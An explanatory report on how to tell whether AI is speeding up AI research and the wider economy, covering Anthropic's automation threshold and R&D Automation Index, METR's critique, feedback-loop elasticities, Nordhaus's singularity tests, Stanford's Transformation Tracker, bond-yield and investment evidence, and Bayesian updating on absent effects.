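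A steady pace of progress can also hide a large effect from AI. In most industries, researchers need ever more effort to keep technology improving at the same rate. If a laboratory's pace would have halved without AI but stayed constant with it, the laboratory would meet Anthropic's threshold, yet outsiders would see no change in the trend.

So far Anthropic has concluded that it is below the threshold. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it judged that the model did not cross the threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

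Outsiders have little basis for checking such judgements. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because its models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about 17 per cent of staff could plausibly disagree. METR also criticised the survey's framing and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people judge these effects.

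METR also objected that research could accelerate a great deal before AI fully automated it. The formula for partial automation supports this, since AI can double the overall pace by making only 56 per cent of the work ten times faster. A model could therefore push a company over the threshold while still being far from replacing a research scientist.

Globaia (2026), a website that charts AI progress, reports that METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026 using internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to this second-hand account, METR put the pace of progress at about double. That would meet the test if it means twice as fast as progress would have been without AI. If it means twice Anthropic's earlier pace, the increase could come partly from compute.

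Model release dates are even weaker evidence. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. He thinks this could be the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it is too early to tell.

### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude does at each level of independence. The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. A system at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test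 and deploy the solution, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says it used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate its own contribution, or give too much credit to whoever wrote the most. If the same model rated both months in the same way, the bias would distort the rise less than it distorted each month's level, and a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is too large for moderate rating errors to explain away. Outsiders could check a sample of the ratings by hand.

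Even a perfectly accurate index would measure Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. That share could rise without research getting faster if Claude took as long over its tasks as a person would, or did work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 projects a year, then has Claude lead 35 more that turn out to be useless. Claude now leads 26 per cent of the projects (35 out of 135), but research is no faster. The index can also miss a speed-up. If Claude led a task in both February and August, but needed a day the first time and an hour the second, its share of the work would not change.

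Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how good the agents are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the usual economic model of AI research for treating quantity as a substitute for quality. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Forecasts need both measures, and Anthropic's index is closer to the share of tasks.

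### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could double the pace of research without causing a runaway acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of researchers, the training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. They express the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In their simplest version, acceleration sustains itself if:

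return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less compute to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In historical data, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

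With these values, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. A 15 per cent rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly 6.5 × 0.15, or one further point, and that point raises productivity again.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that engineers got no clear benefit from AI with the earlier model and were four times as productive with the later one, as Anthropic's staff had estimated. That is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably smaller.

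At 9 per cent, one point of capability leads to about 0.56 of a further point, then 0.32, and so on. Including the original point, these gains add up to about 2.3 points, so the feedback would more than double the effect of any improvement before fading out.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ. The table shows the threshold for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

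| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 per cent and the feedback would already sustain itself. But if AI had only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point, below the threshold in every row of the table. Faster growth in research effort, such as OpenAI's growing use of AI coding, would raise the threshold.

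An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

They also suggest estimating the gain from what companies spend. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI models for research indicates how much that work contributes. An older study of the trade-off between running more AI and running better AI implies that the gain per point is 0.15 to 0.3 times this share. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. No company publishes this share, but if it is well below half,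 this method also puts the feedback below the threshold.

An acceleration that meets the condition may still be temporary. AI is likely to help most with work whose results researchers can check easily, such as making code run faster on a chip. If a program already uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, it can be made at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up while AI found such improvements and slow down again once they ran out, which is a good reason to require a sustained acceleration.

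The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better models bring in, which pay for more compute and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback, along with the effects that research in one sector has on research in others. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite.

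This is consistent with the estimate that feedback is currently too weak, because Davidson and colleagues consider what would follow from full automation of software research, while Anthropic reports that none of its measured work is fully autonomous yet. The simulation doesn't predict when full automation will happen, and no real economy can grow infinitely, so its six-year figure is best read as a sign that growth could accelerate very quickly after full automation.

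### What outside auditors could measure

Evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report concludes that better data would help, but that an intelligence explosion may still be hard to detect in advance or rule out. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'.

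With that access, auditors could fill in many of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for each company's spending on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, the compute used to train its recent models, and the share of its technical advances that came from AI. Spending records would show whether the company had simply bought more of everything in the year its progress sped up.

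Auditors could also measure algorithmic progress more directly. Researchers usually estimate it as a residual, like total factor productivity, by taking the improvement in capability that growth in compute does not explain. A company could instead train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same capability. By one such measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

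Even this has a problem, because some new methods only pay off in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

capability = (algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller) × training compute

If compute and algorithmic efficiency both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Suppose AI doubles algorithmic efficiency to 200, but capability stays at 10,000 until the company doubles its compute, then jumps to 40,000. An auditor who looked at the timing would credit the whole fourfold gain to compute. But doubling compute without the better algorithms would have given 20,000, so half of the final capability depended on AI's contribution.

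A randomised trial would give the most direct evidence. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same number of people and the same compute, then compare how far their projects advanced. This would estimate the productivity gain from a more capable model, which Cunningham and colleagues say is almost entirely unknown. If a trial cost too much, the company could at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

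A trial on a few teams could still overstate the effect on a whole company. A team with a better model can run more experiments if it claims the company's shared chips before other teams do, but if every team had the model, they would all be waiting for the same chips.

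## Signs that should appear before growth rises

Even if AI is already speeding up research inside a few companies, the gain will take time to reach GDP. Economists have therefore looked for leading indicators, measures they expect to change before growth does. Some track early effects of a technology, such as a larger share of income going to the owners of capital. Others, such as bond yields and companies' investment plans, depend on what people believe the technology will do. These can change years before the technology has any effect, but the beliefs behind them may be wrong.

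### When growth can accelerate without limit

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus drafted a paper on what he called the Singularity, a point after which information technology makes economic growth accelerate indefinitely. For practical purposes, he dated it to when growth passes 20 per cent a year. In the revised version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), he pointed out that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53 per cent a year since 1940. He saw no reason why this alone should speed up the whole economy. Information can't replace goods such as food, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

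The outcome of his model depends on how easily information can replace those other inputs. He divides all inputs into "information capital", such as computers and software, and everything else, which he treats as labour. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch between the two. An elasticity of 2 means that when information capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use 2 per cent more of it relative to labour. As information capital gets cheaper, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on it if the elasticity is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1.

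An invented economy shows how much difference this makes. Labour is fixed, and information capital starts with 30 per cent of income. With K for the amount of information capital relative to the start and σ for the elasticity, output is:

output = (0.7 + 0.3 × K^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes K^0.3.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the information capital | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Information capital's share of income at 1,000 times |
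|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 30% |
| 1.25 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 24 | 63% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, labour becomes a bottleneck and output can rise by at most 43 per cent, however good computers get. With an elasticity of 1, each tenfold increase in information capital doubles output. With an elasticity of 1.25, each tenfold increase multiplies output by a growing factor (2.2, then 2.9, then 3.8), because labour matters less and less.

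Growth then becomes self-reinforcing, because the economy invests part of its extra output in more information capital. Nordhaus simulated this with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour, and information capital that became 10 per cent more efficient each year. Growth looked ordinary for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80 per cent. Wages also rose rapidly, even though almost all income went to capital, because total income grew faster than labour's share of it fell.

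Nordhaus uses aircraft to explain why full replacement differs from ordinary labour saving. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none, as with a drone, removes the limit on output per pilot.

He also checked whether consumers could produce a similar effect by shifting their spending towards goods whose prices are falling fast. In American data on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929, falling prices mostly went along with slightly falling shares of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards goods with falling prices could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so growth could not accelerate without limit.

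### Nordhaus's six tests

The model implies several changes that economists could look for well before growth reaches 20 per cent. Nordhaus tested six of them on American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Finding | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Close to 1; the data cannot say which side | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Highest in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
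| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but at least 80 years away |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio fell slowly, then levelled off | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Is hidden progress in computing raising productivity in other industries? | No broad acceleration | Negative |

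In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. The introduction to the published version, Nordhaus (2021) in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, repeats this conclusion but now calls it tentative, and adds that the tests could give early warning. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab lists six indicators from the published article, which match the six tests in the draft.

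The tests provide better evidence that no acceleration was under way than of when one might start. Nordhaus got his dates by extending past trends in a straight line. If capital's share was about 40 per cent in 2015 and rises by 0.47 points a year, it reaches 80 per cent in 2100. This assumes that machines will go on replacing labour no faster than they did after 2000, when few machines could write a paragraph of text. Oliner and Sichel made a similar assumption about computers in 1994, shortly before the growth rate of the hardware stock doubled.

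The most important test is also the least informative, because the estimates cannot distinguish an elasticity slightly below 1, which produces stagnation in the model, from one slightly above 1, which produces a singularity. Nordhaus adds that the elasticity need not be constant. An AI system that could do a new kind of work would presumably raise it, so past data may be a poor guide.

### The Transformation Tracker

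Stanford's Transformation Tracker is a monthly successor to Nordhaus's tests. It keeps three of his six: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital. The Stanford lab dropped the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity because it could not get timely and consistent estimates for them.

It dropped the capital-output ratio because the ratio could move either way. Firms may build up capital before it raises output much, so the ratio could rise at first. But if machines keep improving and no longer need workers, each machine will eventually produce more and the ratio will fall. Nordhaus's own equations have this property if one counts machines without adjusting for their quality.

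The lab added other measures to make twelve. On 1 July 2026 they stood as follows:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research combined; growth of electricity generation |
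| Neutral | Growth of output, of labour productivity and of total factor productivity; growth of energy use; two measures of capital's share along the supply chain |
| Contradictory | None |

The supply-chain measures calculate how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier. Suppose a phone sells for $100. The maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $20 for the owners of its capital and spends $60 on parts, and the parts supplier splits that $60 evenly between wages and capital. Capital receives $20 from the maker and $30 from the supplier, so its share is 50 per cent. At 100 per cent, machines would be making machines with no human labour at any stage, which unlimited growth requires. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever industry has the highest share. Neither was rising in July.

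To rate an indicator, the lab first fits a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, allowing for deviations from the trend that carry over from one period to the next. It then simulates many artificial histories with the same variability, refits the trend to each, and generates a range of values the indicator might have taken after 2019 if no transformation were happening. The latest one-year average counts as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th percentile of this range, as mild evidence if it is between the 80th and the 95th, and as contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th. For shares, the lab applies this method to log(share ÷ (1 − share)), so that no simulated share can go above 100 per cent.

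If nothing were changing, each of the twelve indicators would still have a 5 per cent chance of a strong rating and a 15 per cent chance of a mild one, so chance alone would produce an average of 2.4 positive ratings. The tracker had six. If the indicators were independent, the probability of getting six or more by chance would be about 2 per cent. The true probability is higher because they are far from independent. Software counts towards two of them, and electricity is part of total energy use. This fits the lab's overall verdict that the evidence was not decisive.

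### How an old trend becomes strong evidence

Both strong ratings come from measures that had been rising for years. In its notes, the lab describes each as continuing that trend and mentions no break. The measures qualify as strong because the simulated range after 2010 stays centred on the trend's 2010 value instead of following the trend upward.

Suppose capital's share was 38 per cent in 2010 and was rising by 0.2 points a year, and that chance rarely takes it more than 2 points above its expected level. If that trend continues, the share will be 41.2 per cent in 2026. A test that extended the old trend would predict that figure and treat it as neutral. The lab's method uses 38 per cent as the expected level, so it counts anything above 40 per cent as strong evidence. The old trend alone would take the share to that threshold in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

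The lab deliberately chose a flat baseline because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. This makes sense in Nordhaus's model, where capital's share climbs for decades before growth takes off. Extending every trend would also create the opposite problem. If a share had been falling by 0.2 points a year and then stopped, it would soon be far above its projected path and would earn a strong rating without having risen. With a flat baseline, the share has to recover before it can earn that rating.

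However, "strong" refers only to the distance from 2010. One would expect a slow rise in capital's share that began before modern AI whether AI transforms the economy soon or never does. Nordhaus warned that economists did not understand the rise, and that housing and measurement errors might explain much of it. A clear acceleration would be more useful for forecasting than a continuation of the trend.

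The mild rating for information equipment is a little more interesting because the equipment's share has recovered. Nordhaus had found a falling share for computers and related equipment in his most recent data, but on the lab's similar measure the share is back to levels last seen in the early 2000s. Businesses have changed what they own, but buying equipment is not evidence that it has raised output, and those earlier levels came just after the dot-com boom.

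### Interest rates

Eleven of the tracker's indicators record what has already happened. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, also depend on what people expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued that they should rise in advance of transformative AI whether it turns out well or badly, since people who expect to be rich or dead have little reason to save. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise the argument, greater uncertainty works the other way, because it gives people a reason to save as a precaution. In simplified form:

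real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly probability of extinction + (γ × expected growth of consumption) − allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. With impatience of 1 per cent a year, expected growth of 1 per cent, no risk of extinction and no allowance for uncertainty, the interest rate is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 per cent. The rate rises to 5 per cent if people come to expect growth of 2 per cent, or if they still expect growth of 1 per cent but come to see a 2 per cent chance of extinction each year.

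Investors are unlikely to be certain of either outcome, and this changes the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that consumption will grow by 25 per cent a year for ten years, and that otherwise it will grow by 1 per cent. Expected growth is then about 3.4 per cent a year, which would raise the interest rate by nearly 5 points if the allowance for uncertainty stayed at zero. But the boom affects a bond's price only by making its payment less valuable in one case out of ten. In the boom, people would consume 9.3 times as much, and an extra dollar would be worth about 1 per cent of its present value to them. The bond would be almost worthless, just as it would be if everyone had died. In the other nine cases out of ten, its value is unchanged. The yield on a ten-year bond rises by these amounts:

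| Probability | Rise in yield if the event is a boom (percentage points) | If it is extinction within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 7.4 |

If investors were certain of the boom, the ten-year real rate would be about 58 per cent. Real rates are far below that, so investors as a group are not confident that explosive growth is coming. But a 10 per cent chance would add only about one point to the rate, and inflation fears, government borrowing and central bank policy could easily mask an increase that small.

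An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates and asset prices to argue that investors give transformative AI by 2043 a low probability. On these figures, low rates rule out a high probability in the next ten years, but they cannot distinguish 1 per cent from 5 per cent. Investors may also never have thought much about the question, in which case outsiders could learn nothing new about AI from interest rates.

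The link between interest rates and growth is also less reliable in practice than in the formula. Earlier studies across countries found a weak or even negative relationship. Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and colleagues found a positive one by using rates on longer loans, which are more relevant to a change years away.

The tracker uses the ten-year real rate, which in July was elevated but still within its historical range. Expectations of wealth or disaster can raise this rate, but companies also raise it when they borrow heavily to build data centres, even if lenders think the data centres are a mistake.

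### Bond yields when new models come out

Interest rates have many causes, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. In the July 2026 revision of *Pricing Transformative AI*, now called *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, they examined 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose government bonds over shares because a share price can rise either when investors expect higher profits or when they value future money more. A government bond pays a fixed amount, so its price isolates the value of future money.

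Long-term yields fell around the releases, but they should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. At some maturities the average fall was more than ten basis points (a tenth of a percentage point), and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The declines began before the release dates, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

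Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often dates unconnected to AI would show an equally large change. In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, repeated this 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates gave a more extreme result. In another, they kept the release dates and shifted the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it requires later yield data, so it could use only 22 of the 30 dates. The table gives the probability of a change this large occurring by chance, corrected for testing many maturities.

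| Period around each release | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days each side | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| 30 trading days each side | 0.132 | 0.150 |

Only one of the four results passes the usual 5 per cent standard. Andrews and Farboodi explain that getting a single answer for each test across both periods requires doubling the smaller p-value. That gives about 0.08 for random dates and 0.16 for shifted yields, so the result for all releases together is suggestive at best. Stronger evidence is hard to get from so few events, especially as 16 of the 30 fell in 2025 and their periods overlap heavily.

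Andrews and Farboodi found a clearer pattern when they separated good news about AI progress from bad. For each release, they checked whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, and only that fall was statistically significant. Yields still fell around those releases when they left out any one, two or three events, and when they controlled for economic news. But yields did not rise around the other 13, though one might expect them to if those releases were disappointing. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these were mildly good news, because forecasts on some other questions about AI improved.

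The average fall in yields is too large to accept without question. In the simplest model, with γ at 2, it implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 points. Thirty permanent falls of a tenth of a point would have lowered long-term yields by about three points, but long-term Treasury yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either other news pushed yields up by more than three points, or the falls faded after a few weeks, or the estimates are too high.

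The simple interpretation is also odd. It implies that investors who saw a better AI model became gloomier about growth, or else less worried about extinction. Other economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall although investors expect AI to raise growth:

- The gains may go mainly to people who own shares. Those who hold safe bonds then expect to be worse off, and they pay more for the safety.
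- The gains may go to rich households, which save much of their income and put some of the savings into bonds.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. No single one explains why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news.

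Andrews and Farboodi report that a study by Björkegren, which built on an earlier version of their work, found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their owners can run in full, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The difference may depend on who gets the gains, since a free model leaves less profit for its maker and more for everyone else. But Andrews and Farboodi's own results were similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open-weight at the time, possibly because there were too few such releases to change the average.

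The fall in bond yields is some evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy. It does not yet show whether they expect AI to make people richer, because it is consistent with either higher or lower expected growth.

### What companies' investment implies

Companies also reveal their expectations by what they build. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

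| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ($ billion) | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

They assume that the firms are not throwing money away, so that the last dollar they invest at least breaks even. In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. After a sudden jump in productivity:

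desired capital after the jump ÷ desired capital before = size of the jump × effect of any change in the chance of further jumps

Nobody knows the return that investors demand, but it cancels out of this ratio. Working backwards from the spending expected in 2027, Wachter and Wachter find that productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a factor of about 2.7.

Spending rises sevenfold between 2022 and 2027, much more than 2.7-fold, because the firms have to catch up. Suppose firms in a sector have $1,000 billion of capital and spend $100 billion a year replacing a tenth of it. If they now want $2,700 billion and take three years to get there, they have to spend roughly $670 billion to $780 billion a year. After that, they need only $270 billion a year for replacement. A construction boom can therefore end even if the technology works as its builders hoped.

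The jump of 2.7 would by itself add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50 per cent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, which gives a 25 per cent chance of no further jump, 50 per cent of one and 25 per cent of two. In the abstract they put the extra growth by 2030 at 5 to 58 percentage points, but in the introduction they give about 40 for the highest case.

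Only the bottom of this range comes from the investment figures. The chance of further jumps is an assumption, chosen to represent great uncertainty and to match the wide spread of industry forecasts. Without that assumption, the result is 5 points, or a little over one point a year, which is still many times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent over ten years. But if annual growth rose by a little over one point and stayed there, economists would need about 12 years of ordinary productivity data to detect the change. At the top of the range, annual growth would be about 12 points higher, and a single year's figures would be enough.

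Their results also bear on the argument about interest rates. In their model, long-term growth averages about 7 per cent a year, with a great deal of risk, but the interest rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point because precautionary saving cancels most of the effect of higher expected growth. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points. If they are right, a nearly flat interest rate is consistent with investors taking very fast growth seriously but not counting on it.

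The estimate of 2.7 has weaknesses of its own. None of the five companies had given official guidance for 2027, so the crucial 2027 figure is itself estimated from contracts, leases and financing plans. The 2022 spending includes warehouses and offices, and removing these would make the implied jump larger. Wachter and Wachter also compare the companies' worldwide spending with the American economy.

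A bigger problem is that managers can all be wrong at once. By one comparison, the telecommunications investment boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP, less than the forecast for AI in 2026. Applied to that boom, the same method would also have implied a large rise in productivity, yet many of the investors lost their money. Even if managers are right about their own profits, those profits may be a poor guide to national output. If each company builds data centres mainly to keep customers from moving to a rival, the spending can be rational for each of them and still add much less to GDP than to their costs. But if AI resembles railways, whose owners kept only 7 per cent of the annual return according to Hornbeck and Rotemberg, the companies' spending would greatly understate the country's potential gain.

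## What missing or disputed effects say about a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, then learns that productivity figures show no clear break. The more surprising that would be if transformation were near, the more she should lower her forecast. People who draw opposite conclusions from the same figures mostly disagree about how likely such figures would be if transformation were near.

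### The rule

Bayes' rule says how an observation should change a forecast:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if transformation is near, divided by the probability of the observation if transformation is not near.

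The inputs in this table, and in the others that start from her 20 per cent forecast, are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Observation | Probability if transformation is near | Probability otherwise | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear break, when she expected one | 0.50 | 0.95 | 12% |
| No clear break, when she expected none yet | 0.90 | 0.95 | 19% |
| A productivity rise of unknown cause, judged alone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 29% |

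In the top row, the likelihood ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.95 = 0.53. Her odds fall from 0.25 to 0.13, a probability of about 12 per cent. If she changes only the 0.50 to 0.90, the same flat figures barely affect her forecast.

She shouldn't apply the bottom row on top of one of the others, because they describe the same productivity figures. It is safer to list outcomes that exclude each other:

| What the figures show | Probability if transformation is near | Probability otherwise | Forecast afterwards |
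|---|---|---|---|
| A clear break | 0.10 | 0.05 | 33% |
| An unexplained rise but no clear break | 0.50 | 0.30 | 29% |
| No rise | 0.40 | 0.65 | 13% |

Each column of probabilities adds up to 1, so the outcomes cannot all favour the same conclusion. If a rise would make her more confident, the lack of one has to make her less confident. American productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than before, which fits the middle row if the rise is real.

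A list of missing effects is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Slok, for example, found no sign of AI in productivity or in four other measures. If AI has not yet spread far enough to raise productivity, most of the other four would probably be flat for the same reason, so they add little evidence. Applying a likelihood ratio of 0.53 five times, as if the five results were independent, would cut a 20 per cent forecast too far, to 1 per cent.

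The forecaster also has to consider when within the ten years transformation might come. She might divide her 20 per cent like this:

| Transformation comes | Forecast before | Probability of no clear break today | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 8% | 0.20 | 2% |
| In years 6 to 10 | 12% | 0.90 | 12% |
| Later or never | 80% | 0.95 | 86% |

Her ten-year forecast falls from 20 to 14 per cent, and the entire drop is in the first five years. Flat figures in 2026 are much stronger evidence against transformation by 2029 than by 2035.

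### Effects with a disputed cause

Researchers have detected a shortage of young workers in jobs exposed to AI but have not firmly attributed it to AI. Suppose that AI would produce such a shortage with a probability of 0.6 if transformation were near and 0.3 otherwise. If nothing else could produce the shortage, seeing it would raise a 20 per cent forecast of near transformation to 33 per cent.

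Now suppose that remote work or a change in the market for graduates would produce a similar gap 40 per cent of the time, whatever AI does. The gap fails to appear only if neither AI nor these other causes produce it, so its probability is 1 − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.76 if transformation is near and 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58 otherwise. The forecast then rises only to 25 per cent. If the other causes would produce a gap 90 per cent of the time, the forecast stays at about 20 per cent.

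If economists rule out remote work as the cause of the gap, the gap becomes better evidence about AI, even if their estimate of its size stays the same. To use it as evidence for transformative AI, they would still have to show that AI on the way to transforming the economy is more likely to produce such a gap than AI that is merely useful. If both are equally likely to produce it, the forecast should stay the same even when the gap is known to come from AI.

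### AI as a skilled newcomer

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's small effect outside coding is strong evidence that today's models lack the abilities most jobs require. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the common explanation, that technologies take a long time to spread, "cope".

Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" join an economy immediately. Electric motors needed new factories, but a capable newcomer finds out what an employer needs and starts doing it. Patel argues that human-like AI would join even more easily, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and share what it learned with every copy of itself. An employer also takes a risk on each new person, but could keep adding copies of an AI that had already done the job well.

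Patel attributes the missing effects to models' inability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares slides differently and every job contains many such tasks, so training a model for each one would cost more than it was worth. He thinks AI companies' heavy spending on training models to use particular software suggests that they expect this weakness to last.

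Byrnes's comparison works best for one newcomer at a time. A firm that hires an immigrant engineer already has a desk, a manager and a contract for her, and the law determines who is responsible for her mistakes. An AI system that could do her work might still lack the licence or legal standing to do it. Many newcomers arriving together would also need more equipment or, if they were AI systems, more computing power.

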